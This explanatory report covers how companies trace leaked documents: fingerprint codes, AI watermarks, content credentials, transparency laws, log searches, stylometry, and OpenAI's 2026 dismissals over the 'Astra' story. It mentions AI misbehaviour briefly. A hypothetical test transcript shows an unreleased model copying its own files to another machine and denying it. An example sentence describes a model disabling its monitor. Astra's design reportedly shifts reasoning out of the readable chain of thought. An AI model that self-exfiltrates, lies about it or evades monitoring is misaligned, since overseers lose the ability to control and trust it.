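Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, cut this to roughly its square root by assigning the marks at random. For each place in the document, software picks a secret probability *p*, then gives each recipient version 1 with probability *p* and version 0 otherwise. After a leak, it scores every recipient at each place where the leaked copy has version 1. Recipients who also received version 1 gain √((1−*p*)/*p*) points, and those who received version 0 lose √(*p*/(1−*p*)) points. If *p* is 0.1, a match gains three points and a mismatch loses a third of a point, because sharing a rare version is stronger evidence than sharing a common one. An innocent person's score should average zero. The employer accuses only people whose total passes a threshold.

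The number of marks in Tardos's original code is

100*c*²⌈ln(1/*ε*)⌉

where *c* is the number of colluders that the code has to withstand, *ε* is the chance of accusing a given innocent person, ln is the natural logarithm and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the invented company wants to withstand two colluders and accept a 1% chance of accusing anyone innocent. It has to divide that 1% among 3,000 people, so *ε* is 1 in 300,000. The logarithm of 300,000 is about 12.6, which rounds up to 13, and 100 × 4 × 13 comes to 5,200 marks. The threshold is then 520 points, while the standard deviation of an innocent person's score is at most about 72.

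The company needed only twelve marks when nobody colluded. At one or two marks per sentence, 5,200 marks would take at least 2,600 sentences, about as many as in a short novel. Marking video is no easier. *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, by Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, is mainly about films, and Škorić and colleagues give a typical capacity of about seven readable marks per minute. At that rate, a recording would have to run for more than 12 hours to hold 5,200 marks.

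Later researchers made the code much shorter. Škorić and colleagues calculated that about a fifth of the length is typically enough if the scores follow a normal distribution. Blayer and Tassa proved that about a quarter is enough, and in their simulations a sixteenth or less was enough. A sixteenth of 5,200 is 325 marks, which would fit in a long report but not in a memo. For large groups of colluders, the best methods lower the constant from 100 to about 2, according to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019), but that figure doesn't carry over directly to a group of two. Tardos proved that nobody can improve on the *c*², so ten colluders will always require roughly 25 times as many marks as two.

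Part of Blayer and Tassa's saving comes from accepting a higher chance that the colluders escape. They reason that accusing an innocent person is much worse than missing a pirate, who will probably try again. A false accusation is just as serious for an employee, but whistleblowers may be less likely to try again, since many have only one thing to disclose. An employer who expects only one chance to catch a whistleblower may be less willing to let a suspect go.

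Tardos's code protects innocent people no matter how many others collude, and a larger group only improves the colluders' chances of escaping. But the proof assumes that the colluders use the versions they were given, so it doesn't cover a leaked copy that someone has reworded throughout.

### When a mark points to the wrong person

Even a correctly read mark identifies only a copy, and someone still has to find out who passed that copy on. In April 2026, for example, a separatist group in the Canadian province of Alberta, the Centurion Project, had a searchable database online with the names and addresses of nearly three million Alberta voters. The province's elections agency adds fake names to every copy of its voter list. Global News reports that, after an anonymous tip, investigators matched the fake names in the database to the copy that the Republican Party of Alberta, a pro-independence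 party, had legally received in 2025.

That was quick, but it didn't explain how the group got the list. The agency's lawyer, Joey Redman, told the court that someone from the party might have provided it, or that it might have been "left out on a desk and somebody picked it up". Several investigations were still under way on 1 December, according to *Alberta’s elections agency calls for stricter voter list changes, more authority* (Farrell, 2026). Elections Alberta also announced in its *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026) that staff would check incoming petitions for the party's fake names and look more closely at any that contained one.

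Copies also circulate inside companies. If a manager forwards a memo to six colleagues, all seven people have a copy with the manager's mark. A canary trap at Tesla reportedly failed this way when the company's general counsel forwarded his own copy, which gave everyone else a version they could leak without revealing their own marks. Shared accounts cause a similar problem. If a team uses one login for a test system, or an assistant reads a director's email, the mark identifies the account holder regardless of who was using the account.

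A misread code can also implicate the wrong employee, and short codes make this more likely. With twelve marks, 3,000 copies use 73% of the possible combinations. If software gets a single mark wrong, perhaps because a newspaper corrected a comma, the result will usually be another employee's code. Twenty marks would give more than a million combinations and cut the chance of such a match to about 0.3%. The extra eight marks protect innocent people, but an employer who only wants to tell the copies apart doesn't need them. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that editing and paraphrasing can affect detection, and that a watermark should not be the only evidence when the stakes are high.

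Someone could also frame an employee. A colleague who gets into the employee's mailbox can leak the copy in it. Anyone with access to the system that makes the copies can do the same, because an ordinary scheme lets the employer reproduce any copy. *Attestream*'s signed record would not help the accused employee, because it shows only that they received the copy.

Cryptographers have worked on this last problem under the name asymmetric fingerprinting. The sender never learns exactly what the recipient's copy contains, so nobody on the sender's side can produce it beforehand, but the sender can still recognise it after a leak. *Communication optimal Tardos based asymmetric fingerprinting* presents a version built on Tardos's codes that adds little to the data sent. Such a scheme would prevent the company's staff from framing an employee by generating the employee's copy themselves, but it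 would not prevent a colleague from stealing the finished copy. The access log may not clear the employee of such a theft either, because a thief who used the employee's account would appear in the log under the employee's name.

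## Does a watermark on AI-generated text or images reveal who used the model?

Suppose an employee of an AI company wants to show outsiders a transcript of a safety test in which an unreleased model, asked to fix a software bug, copied its own files to another machine and then denied it. The company's software may have put a watermark in the model's wording. If the employee exports the conversation as a PDF, the file may also contain signed data about the software that made it. The transcript also includes the prompts that someone at the company wrote, and perhaps a folder name containing a login.

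A watermark is unlikely to identify the employee who used the model. AI companies generally use the same mark for all users, so it shows only whose model was involved. The exact wording of a text is more dangerous, because the company can search its records for the conversation that produced it.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, and at many steps several tokens would work. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed hiding a signal in those choices. Fernandez and colleagues later used this method of green and red words to mark existing documents.

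At each step, the software adds a fixed amount to the model's score for every token that a secret key makes green, as *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) describes. Adding 2, for example, multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If "alarming" is green, "worrying" is red and the model would otherwise choose each half the time, it now chooses "alarming" about 88% of the time. The mark has little effect where only one word is right. If the model gives a red word a 99.9% probability, as it might for the surname of a famous person, the chance of a green one rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%.

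The detector turns its count of green tokens into a score. The usual one, which *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) also uses, is

z = (*g* − *γT*)/√(*Tγ*(1−*γ*))

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text, *g* is the number of green ones and *γ* is the fraction of the vocabulary that is green. *γT* is the number of green tokens to expect by chance, and the square root is the standard deviation of that number.

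In a passage of 200 tokens with half the vocabulary green, chance would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector counts 130 green tokens, *z* is about 4.2. By the bell-curve approximation, about one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

If all users share one key, that score is strong evidence that the text or image came from the company's model, but it doesn't help identify the user. A company could instead give each of 3,000 users a separate key. Testing all 3,000 keys would raise the chance of at least one false match to about 3%. If only 30 people had access to the unreleased model, the company could test just their keys, and the chance would fall to about 0.03%. Personal keys would therefore work best when the anonymity set is already small.

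### The marks that companies use

Google's SynthID-Text chooses words through a tournament, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. In a small example, the model would draw eight candidates for the next token using its normal probabilities, so a likely token might appear several times. A function based on a secret key scores the candidates, and the higher-scoring one in each pair advances. The model writes the token that remains after three rounds. A detector later checks whether the words in a text score higher than expected by chance. In a test on nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini, users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally.

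Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude. OpenAI's own method, textGrain, prepares several adjusted sets of probabilities for the next token, which average out to the model's original ones. The secret key selects one set, and the model then picks the token at random using those probabilities.

| Company | Text | Images and other files |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text in new Claude models, worldwide | Content credentials on supported file types |
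| OpenAI | textGrain in ChatGPT in the EU, and optional for developers elsewhere | Content credentials and SynthID on images, SynthID on audio, content credentials on exported PDFs |
| Google | SynthID on most generated text | SynthID on most generated images, audio and video |

The entry for Google comes from Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. Anthropic and OpenAI say that their marks contain nothing about the user or their organisation.

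A detector can miss watermarked text, especially after someone edits it. In *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, Rijo (2026) reports that the detector for textGrain, OpenAI's watermark, catches about 80% of marked 200-token passages when the company sets it to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. That figure falls to 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. Detection also varies by language. In OpenAI's test of the EU's 24 official languages, the detector caught 69% of Spanish texts but only 42% of Romanian ones. OpenAI then strengthened the mark for the weaker languages.

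A 1% error rate may be acceptable for labelling web pages, but an investigator who tried 3,000 employees' personal keys at that rate would match about 30 innocent people.

The employee's transcript may have no watermark. Anthropic's commitment to mark new models covers Claude's apps, its coding tool and the service for outside developers, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI and the law. But the commitment leaves unclear whether text from a model still in testing would be marked.

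### Watermarks that could name a user

Researchers have already designed text watermarks that identify the user. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that runs romance scams. Detecting that its messages are AI-generated might get the chatbot banned from one platform, but the scammer could move to another. Stopping the scammer requires tracing the text to the account that produced it.

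A separate key for each user would identify who generated a text, but a detector would have to try every key. That would be too slow for ChatGPT, which reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users at the time. Cohen and colleagues instead give each user a binary number and keep two keys for each digit, one for zero and one for one. The software marks the user's text with the matching key for every digit, and the detector reads the number back. Twelve digits (24 keys) are enough for 3,000 employees, and 28 digits (56 keys) are enough for 180 million users.

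Encoding a user's full number takes more text than showing that a mark is present, so a short excerpt might reveal only that the model wrote it, while a longer one could be traced to an individual. Cohen and colleagues also use collusion-resistant codes like Boneh and Shaw's, so that users who mix their outputs cannot frame an innocent person. They prove that nobody can practically distinguish marked text from unmarked text without the keys, so an employee could not discover such a mark by studying the model's answers.

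Images can hold much longer messages. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's image watermark that can store 136 binary digits in a 512-by-512-pixel image. Thirty-three binary digits would be enough to give everyone on Earth a different number. Google has used SynthID to mark more than ten billion images and video frames. When it supplies the system to other companies, the hidden message distinguishes those companies from one another. The paper discusses giving individual users their own numbers as something other researchers have simulated.

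No major AI company has announced that its public watermark identifies individual users, and there is no public evidence that any company secretly marks model output to identify its own staff. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements about their products do not rule out such marks in internal systems. A company that already watermarks text could add them fairly easily by using the same software with a different key for each employee.

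### Matching a transcript to the company's own logs

A company that runs a model on its own servers can trace a transcript more simply if it stores every prompt and answer, along with the account and the time. NIST warned that this kind of archive could be used to trace unmarked text. If a newspaper prints a paragraph from the transcript, an investigator can search the usage logs for a sentence from that paragraph.

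Even a short quotation can be distinctive. Suppose a model's output has as much randomness as one coin toss for every two tokens, which is modest for ordinary prose. It would then repeat a given 40-token sentence about once in a million attempts at the same prompt, and a given 200-token answer about once in 10<sup>30</sup>. Stock phrases are much less distinctive. A standard refusal might appear in thousands of conversations, and a model set to always choose the most likely token may give the same answer to everyone who asks the same question.

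Rewording the transcript defeats an exact search, but software can also look for close matches. Gowal and colleagues explored this for images. Their software reduces each image to a short list of numbers and stores it. To trace an image later, the software looks for the stored list most similar to that image's own. They warn that false matches increase as the archive grows and that storing the data is expensive, so a company would need to limit how long it keeps the records. Both problems would be smaller for an unreleased model, which produces far less material than a public service.

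A company may have legitimate reasons to keep such an archive. According to PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, the EU's code of practice on marking AI content mentions logging as well as watermarks and metadata. Staff also need records of safety tests so they can check and repeat the tests. An employee should not count on the company having deleted a particular conversation.

A match in the usage log identifies the account that ran the conversation, which may not belong to the source. If an engineer starts an automated test that produces 5,000 conversations, and one of a dozen colleagues who read the results leaks a transcript, the usage log will identify the engineer. The company would then need the access log for the results to find out who else had seen the transcript. An employee who runs the test personally, perhaps to document a danger, will appear in both logs.

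### What content credentials record

Files can contain more detailed provenance than plain text. Under the C2PA standard, a content credential begins with statements about the file, such as which software created it, when, and what edits it has had. The software computes a hash of each statement and of the file's content, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. If anyone later changes a statement or the content, the hashes no longer match. A valid signature shows who vouched for the statements and that nobody has altered them, but the statements can still be false.

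For an AI-generated file, the signer is usually the AI company. Anthropic attaches a signed credential to supported image files to show that Claude made or processed them, and says the credential contains nothing that identifies the user. OpenAI adds credentials to PDFs exported from supported tools, so an employee who uses ChatGPT to turn a transcript into a PDF may add one without thinking about it. Pasting the same words into a plain text file does not copy the credential.

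The core standard does not require a person's name. A creator can add one through a separate identity statement, which may link the file to a verified name or a social media account. Other optional fields can record the author, a location or a camera's serial number. Even without any of this information, a signing certificate used by only one laptop or small office can link files to one another.

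Someone who edits a file can redact some of its earlier statements, such as the location. But the new credential must record that a statement of that type is missing, so a reader can see that someone removed a location but not what the location was. The editor cannot redact the history of actions or the hash that ties the credential to the content.

Removing the whole credential is easier, and taking a screenshot does this automatically. However, according to TechInformed, C2PA allows "durable" credentials, which have a copy stored elsewhere. Software can find that copy through an invisible watermark in the picture or by comparing the picture with a database, so deleting the metadata from a leaked image does not break its link to the original record.

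Privacy advocates have two main objections to content credentials. Software may add personal details by default, as in the WITNESS scenario about the filmmaker, and a government could make an optional identity field compulsory. The coalition answers that its standard keeps identity optional and allows redaction, but these features offer little protection to an employee whose employer chooses the software and its settings.

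### What the law requires in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry marks that software can read. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm, notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, so the transition period has now ended. The act generally exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, so many transcripts of unreleased models are probably exempt.

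The EU rule requires a mark showing that AI made the content, but the mark does not have to identify the user. The act does not expressly forbid a mark that identifies the user. However, EU data protection law would treat a number that a provider can link to a person as personal data, and the provider would need a legal basis for using it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. More than 180 organisations had signed the code by early August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). PLMJ says the code recommends extra metadata only if the metadata contains no personal or commercial data. OpenAI notes that the code does not require watermarks in code snippets or in text shorter than 200 tokens.

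California's law requires a "unique identifier" in AI-generated images, video and audio, which a provider could use to trace a leaked file to the account that generated it. The law doesn't require marks in text.

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) defines provenance data as "personal" if it includes personal information, or a unique detail about a device, system or service that could reasonably be associated with a particular user. A provider's public detection tool must not reveal such data, and the provider may not keep any that it finds in uploaded files. But the act does not forbid putting such data into a file.

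A 2025 amendment left a gap in this protection by excluding information inside a digital signature from the definition of personal data. From 1 January 2027, it also bars large online platforms from knowingly stripping signatures or non-personal provenance data from files if they can technically avoid it. Platforms that remove metadata today protect some sources by accident, and the amendment would end much of that protection. If a photographer's name is in the signature, it could stay with the picture wherever people share it.

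The state has since amended the law again through SB 1000, which CalMatters (2026) lists as law from 30 September 2026. In August, the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) wrote that the bill would revise the hidden disclosure, extend the act to smaller public AI systems and replace the detection tool with a verification tool that has stronger privacy limits. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill removed the term "personal provenance data". The 2024 provisions on identifiers and personal data may therefore no longer apply in their original form.

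### What helps a journalist can also help the employer

A journalist who receives the employee's transcript has to find out whether it is genuine. Provenance data can help, and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) includes journalists among the people it is for. But the employer can often use the same data to search for the source.

| Part of the transcript | Use to a journalist | Use to the employer |
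|---|---|---|
| Standard text watermark | Evidence that the company's model wrote or edited the text, if somebody with a detector checks it | Little, since its logs can usually confirm the same thing |
| Signed metadata | Evidence of which software made the file, and when | A time and a model version to look up in its logs |
| The model's exact words | A record of what the model did | The conversation the words came from |
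| Prompts and settings | A way to judge whether somebody steered the model into the behaviour | The account that ran the test, and perhaps the writing style of its designer |

The text watermark is of limited use to the journalist because anyone with access to a model can ask it to write a confession, which will have the same watermark as any other answer. To show that the model behaved dangerously without encouragement, the journalist needs the prompts and settings, which are among the easiest parts of the transcript to trace.

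Checking the mark can also alert the company. Only OpenAI and people it approves can use its text detector, and it accepts applications mainly from research institutions. Its public tool for images, audio and PDFs requires users to upload the file. OpenAI says it uses uploads only for the check and does not store them unless the law requires it. Even so, a journalist who uploads a leaked file sends the company a copy before publication, much as The Intercept did when it gave Winner's document to the NSA.

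Signed metadata is safer to check, because independent C2PA software can read it without sending the file to the AI company. The journalist can check the original privately and then publish quotations without the file. That keeps the metadata from the employer, but the employer can still match the quotations to the usage logs. A cryptographic proof that hides the signer's identity would not prevent this matching if the journalist published the model's words alongside it.

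## How do AI companies look for the source of a disclosure?

When a company's confidential information appears in the news, its security staff can look for the source even without a watermark. They can find which documents contain the published facts, who opened them and who has been in touch with the reporter. If the source wrote an anonymous letter, they can compare its style with employees' writing. Investigators used to do nearly all of this by hand, but language models can now do a good part of it in minutes.

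### Access logs

An investigator usually begins by listing the facts in the article that only an insider could know. They then find the files that contain each fact and look up who opened them. Depending on the settings, the access records may also include previews, changes to sharing permissions and what employees searched for.

A company can narrow its list of possible sources much faster when a disclosure contains several facts instead of one. Suppose an article about a company with 3,000 employees contains three secrets, which 300, 200 and 150 employees had access to. If access to each secret were independent, only about one employee would be expected to have access to all three. In practice, the number would be larger, because colleagues on the same team tend to open the same files.

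The calculation also assumes that one person supplied all three facts, but reporters often combine information from several people. If one employee disclosed the first fact and another the second, neither needs to have known both, and everyone who did know both may be innocent.

Access logs also do not identify people who learned the facts without opening a file. An employee might hear about a failed safety test over lunch or see the results on a colleague's screen.

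### Searching messages with a language model

In February 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's security team uses a custom version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises how it works. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the team gives the text to the system. The system can search employee emails, internal documents and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. It finds files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them.

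A language model can recognise the same fact in different words, which a keyword search cannot do. Suppose a memo contains the sentence "the evaluation was halted after the model disabled its own monitor", and a newspaper writes that testers stopped an experiment because an AI had switched off its supervision. A good model would probably connect the two. Paraphrasing removes most hidden marks, but it would give a source little protection against this kind of search.

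The report relies on one unnamed person familiar with the matter. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what makes this version of ChatGPT special. The Decoder suggests it may be related to an internal data analysis agent that can draw on Slack messages and Google Docs, which OpenAI engineers have described publicly. There is no publicly known case of the tool identifying a source, and OpenAI has not published how often it points to the wrong people.

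Such a tool makes searching easier, even if it never catches anyone. A manual search through thousands of messages takes staff time, so a company might save it for serious leaks. It could run an automated search after every unwelcome article, including one about a safety problem the public has good reason to know about.

The system still only produces a list of people with access to the fact. If the fact appeared in a Slack channel with 400 members, the list has at least 400 names. The system can also miss a conversation or a handwritten note, and investigators who trust its list may not look for other routes. Employers may also be able to get direct messages, since Slack lets those on some plans export them.

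### Laptops and personal phones

An employer has the most control over the devices it owns. Management software on a company laptop can record which programs run, which files the user copies to a USB stick and which websites they upload to. Some products also take screenshots at intervals. An employee who writes to a journalist on a company laptop may therefore leave a record even if they avoid the company's email.

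An employer normally needs the owner's help to search a personal phone. Security staff can ask an employee to unlock it during a meeting. The employee may fear that refusing will make them look guilty or get them fired, whatever the law says about the request. Agreeing may reveal conversations with doctors, relatives, and colleagues who have their own concerns.

Signal's disappearing messages limit what such an inspection can find, but the chat itself may still show the contact's name and the timer setting. The setting is weak evidence of a leak, because Signal lets users turn on a timer for all new chats and many people do so for ordinary privacy. An innocent employee also cannot use expired messages to show that they wrote nothing confidential.

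### Comparing writing styles

Writing style can help an investigator identify a source only if the source's own words are available. An employee's anonymous complaint to a company hotline provides them, while a news article is mostly in the journalist's words. The company may have years of that employee's emails and Slack messages to compare with the complaint.

Older software identified authors by counting common words, punctuation and other writing habits. *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) tested such methods on the writing of 100,000 bloggers. The software's first guess was right more than 20% of the time, compared with once in 100,000 for a random guess. When the researchers allowed it to give no answer, more than 80% of its guesses were correct, but it identified only about half as many authors.

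Language models can also identify an anonymous writer from what they write about. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model extracts identifying details from a person's anonymous posts, software searches a database for people with similar details, and a model compares the closest candidates and decides whether any is the same person. The researchers tested it on users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose LinkedIn profiles they already knew, and on Reddit accounts that they had split into two. In the best setting, the system identified 68% of the people, with 90% of its identifications correct. The best method without a language model identified almost none at that accuracy.

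In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li tried something closer to a leak investigation. Anthropic had published anonymized interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI. Li gave some of the transcripts to widely available models that could search the web, and the models linked six of 24 interviews to specific scientific papers, and so to their authors.

Neither experiment tested employees who were trying to hide. The Hacker News users had made their own link to LinkedIn public, so they may have been less careful than a whistleblower. But an employer has far fewer candidates to consider, more of their writing and better knowledge of their work. A complaint that mentions a particular test, a team meeting and a conversation with a manager could identify its author even after a chatbot has rewritten every sentence.

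Disguising one's writing style worked well against older methods of identifying authors. In *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012), people with no training tried to hide their style, and the software identified them no better than chance. When they imitated another writer, they fooled it up to 67% of the time. Newer systems may be harder to fool, but an employer shouldn't rule out that someone has imitated a colleague's style to frame them.

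As with a separate watermark key for each employee, a style match is much stronger evidence when the list of suspects is short. Suppose software matches a letter to its true author 80% of the time and to any given innocent person 2% of the time. Among 3,000 employees, it would match about 60 innocent people, so each person matched would have only about a 1% chance of being the author. Among 12 suspects, that chance would be about 78% if the list included the author and zero if it didn't.

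### From 3,000 employees to two

Investigators therefore tend to combine methods. For example, a newspaper might report the results of a failed safety test at an AI company with 3,000 employees and quote a remark from a meeting about the test. The company might then find that 60 people opened the memo with the results and that 12 of them attended the meeting. Records show that two of those 12 had emails or calls with the reporter.

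Each step in narrowing the list from 3,000 people to two could have removed the real source, so the result is less conclusive than it looks. The percentages below are invented. Each is the chance that the source is still on the list after that step, assuming they were on it before.

| Step | People left | How the step could miss the source | Chance of keeping the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the memo | 60 | The source heard the results from a colleague | 85% |
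| Attended the meeting | 12 | The reporter learned of the remark from somebody else | 80% |
| Had recorded contact with the reporter | 2 | The source used a personal phone | 75% |

Multiplying the three percentages gives a 51% chance that the source is one of the two, so if nothing else separates them, each has roughly a one in four chance of being the source. There is a 49% chance that both are innocent. If only one person passed on the results, a company that dismissed both would dismiss at least one innocent employee.

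The last step is the most misleading. People who work on AI safety often know reporters from conferences, earlier jobs or approved interviews. If one in six of them has a record of ordinary contact with a reporter, a group of 12 will contain two such people on average, even when nobody in it has leaked anything. A careful source would avoid recorded contact, so investigators may single out people who saw no reason to hide their contact.

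More specific evidence could change the odds. Coincidence would be much less likely if one of the two had sent the reporter a file the same size as the memo an hour after opening it. An investigator should also look for evidence that could clear each suspect, such as proof that the reporter already had the results before that person opened the memo.

### The OpenAI dismissals of 2026

OpenAI's search for the source of a news story in September 2026 is the best-documented recent case at an AI company. Much of the public information about it comes from press reports based on unnamed sources, and the two sides disagree about the main points.

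On 1 September, The Information published an article about Astra, a model that OpenAI was about to release. The Information's podcast episode from the next day, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026), describes the model's design as a "looping reasoning architecture". Such a model runs the same part of its network several times before it writes the next word. It can then do more of its reasoning in numbers inside the network and less in its chain of thought, the written steps that people can read and monitor.

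In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), safety experts worried mainly about the precedent. Several feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. In a letter dated 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had assessed how the design would affect oversight, and why it had released a model that it acknowledged was harder to monitor. Whoever spoke to The Information had disclosed something that was important to the public but also commercially valuable.

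OpenAI reportedly treated the article as a possible leak of design details. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, the company suspected three employees of passing the details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. They were Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who worked on making models' reasoning possible to monitor, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. In September, the security team reportedly called them into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their Signal chats. The team reportedly found that some of the three had been messaging Greenblatt with disappearing messages turned on.

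The Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that an investigation had confirmed the mishandling, which broke company policy. Korbak later said that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

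A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They deny being the source of The Information's article and say they do not know who was. They add that they had no motive, because the article undermined their work to get AI companies to agree limits on models that nobody can monitor. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they believe is based on a mistake and which OpenAI never raised with them.

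The three report different reasons for their dismissals. The accounts below come from the letter, Free Press Journal and Forlini's (2026) *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. METR is an independent nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach.

| Researcher | Reason, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
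| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was METR's technical contact, so talking to it was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | The company gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and senior executives knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |

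OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied retaliation, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes it as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not describe the violations or link the dismissals to METR. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

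The reported phone inspections became widely known later in October. The headline of the Journal's account, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), focused on the Signal chats. The existence of those chats does not show what they contained. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and no public evidence shows otherwise.

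On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about three people the company had fired. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the members called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what they had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach.

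The letter contained 11 sets of questions with a deadline of 13 November, but OpenAI had no legal duty to answer. The company had taken three weeks to reply to an earlier letter from Representative Casar about its security incidents, and his office called that reply insufficient because it did not include the logs he had asked for (Representative Casar's office, 2026). As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer to the October letter, and none of the three researchers appears to have sued.

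Nobody has publicly shown that Korbak, Wang or Balesni was The Information's source, and OpenAI has not said so in its statements. If their denial is true, OpenAI looked for one leak and dismissed three people for other conduct, while the source may still work there. Any search of phones and messages can have this effect, because it uncovers contacts and rule-breaking unrelated to the article that prompted it.

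Much of the dispute is about what the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the letter describes policies that the company was developing during the Hugging Face investigation. The written rules from that summer would help settle this, as would evidence of whether colleagues who communicated with outsiders in the same way kept their jobs. Wang's account should be the easiest to check. An email log would show when she opened the message, and the IT department's records should show whether she had asked for her access to be removed. But her former employer holds those records.

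### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that OpenAI had fired safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and his colleague Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. It was unclear at the time what either was supposed to have leaked.

Aschenbrenner gave his version on a podcast that June, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*. By his account, about six months before his dismissal he shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers for feedback, after removing what he considered confidential. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) in 2027 or 2028. He had also sent the board a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. He says OpenAI told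 him that this memo was why it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure.

Aschenbrenner and the three researchers dismissed in 2026 had all raised safety or security concerns, and OpenAI accused all of them of mishandling information. This may suggest a link between raising concerns and being accused, but people who feel wrongly dismissed are more likely to speak publicly than people who know they leaked a secret. A court or outside reviewer could read the document at issue in Aschenbrenner's case, while some of the messages in the later case may no longer exist.

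### Why companies want to trace leaks

AI companies have secrets that rivals and foreign governments want. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied internal files about the company's AI chips and computing systems into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted them into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He was also working with technology companies in China. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China, so the entry log falsely showed him entering the building.

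Shortly before the dismissals, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI was arrested for allegedly bugging a room where executives held sensitive meetings, according to Free Press Journal. The allegation may have made security staff especially suspicious in September.

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the most valuable target for theft. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to develop it and try to remove its safeguards. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* describes an "insider risk" team at OpenAI whose job includes stopping employees from passing weights to outsiders. Trade secret law gives companies another reason to investigate, because it protects only information the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret.

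At the start of a search, a spy and a whistleblower can look the same, since both may appear in the logs as someone who downloaded a file they did not need for their work. A company that promised never to look for the source of a leak would be easier to steal from.

A company can protect its model weights without reading anyone's messages. A model with a trillion parameters takes up roughly a terabyte at one byte per parameter, about ten million times as much as a 100-kilobyte memo. Limits on how much data can leave a system would slow the theft of the model without affecting the memo. Anthropic described such limits in May 2025 when it tightened security for its models, along with a rule that more than one person must approve access to the weights.

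However, size limits do not protect ideas, because an engineer could explain the main point of Astra's design in a few sentences on Signal and might save a competitor months of work. OpenAI therefore had a plausible security reason to investigate The Information's article, even though the same facts mattered to the public. That reason supports finding out whether design details had reached a competitor, but it is a weaker reason to punish an employee for telling a safety evaluator about a danger.

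### What other AI companies disclose

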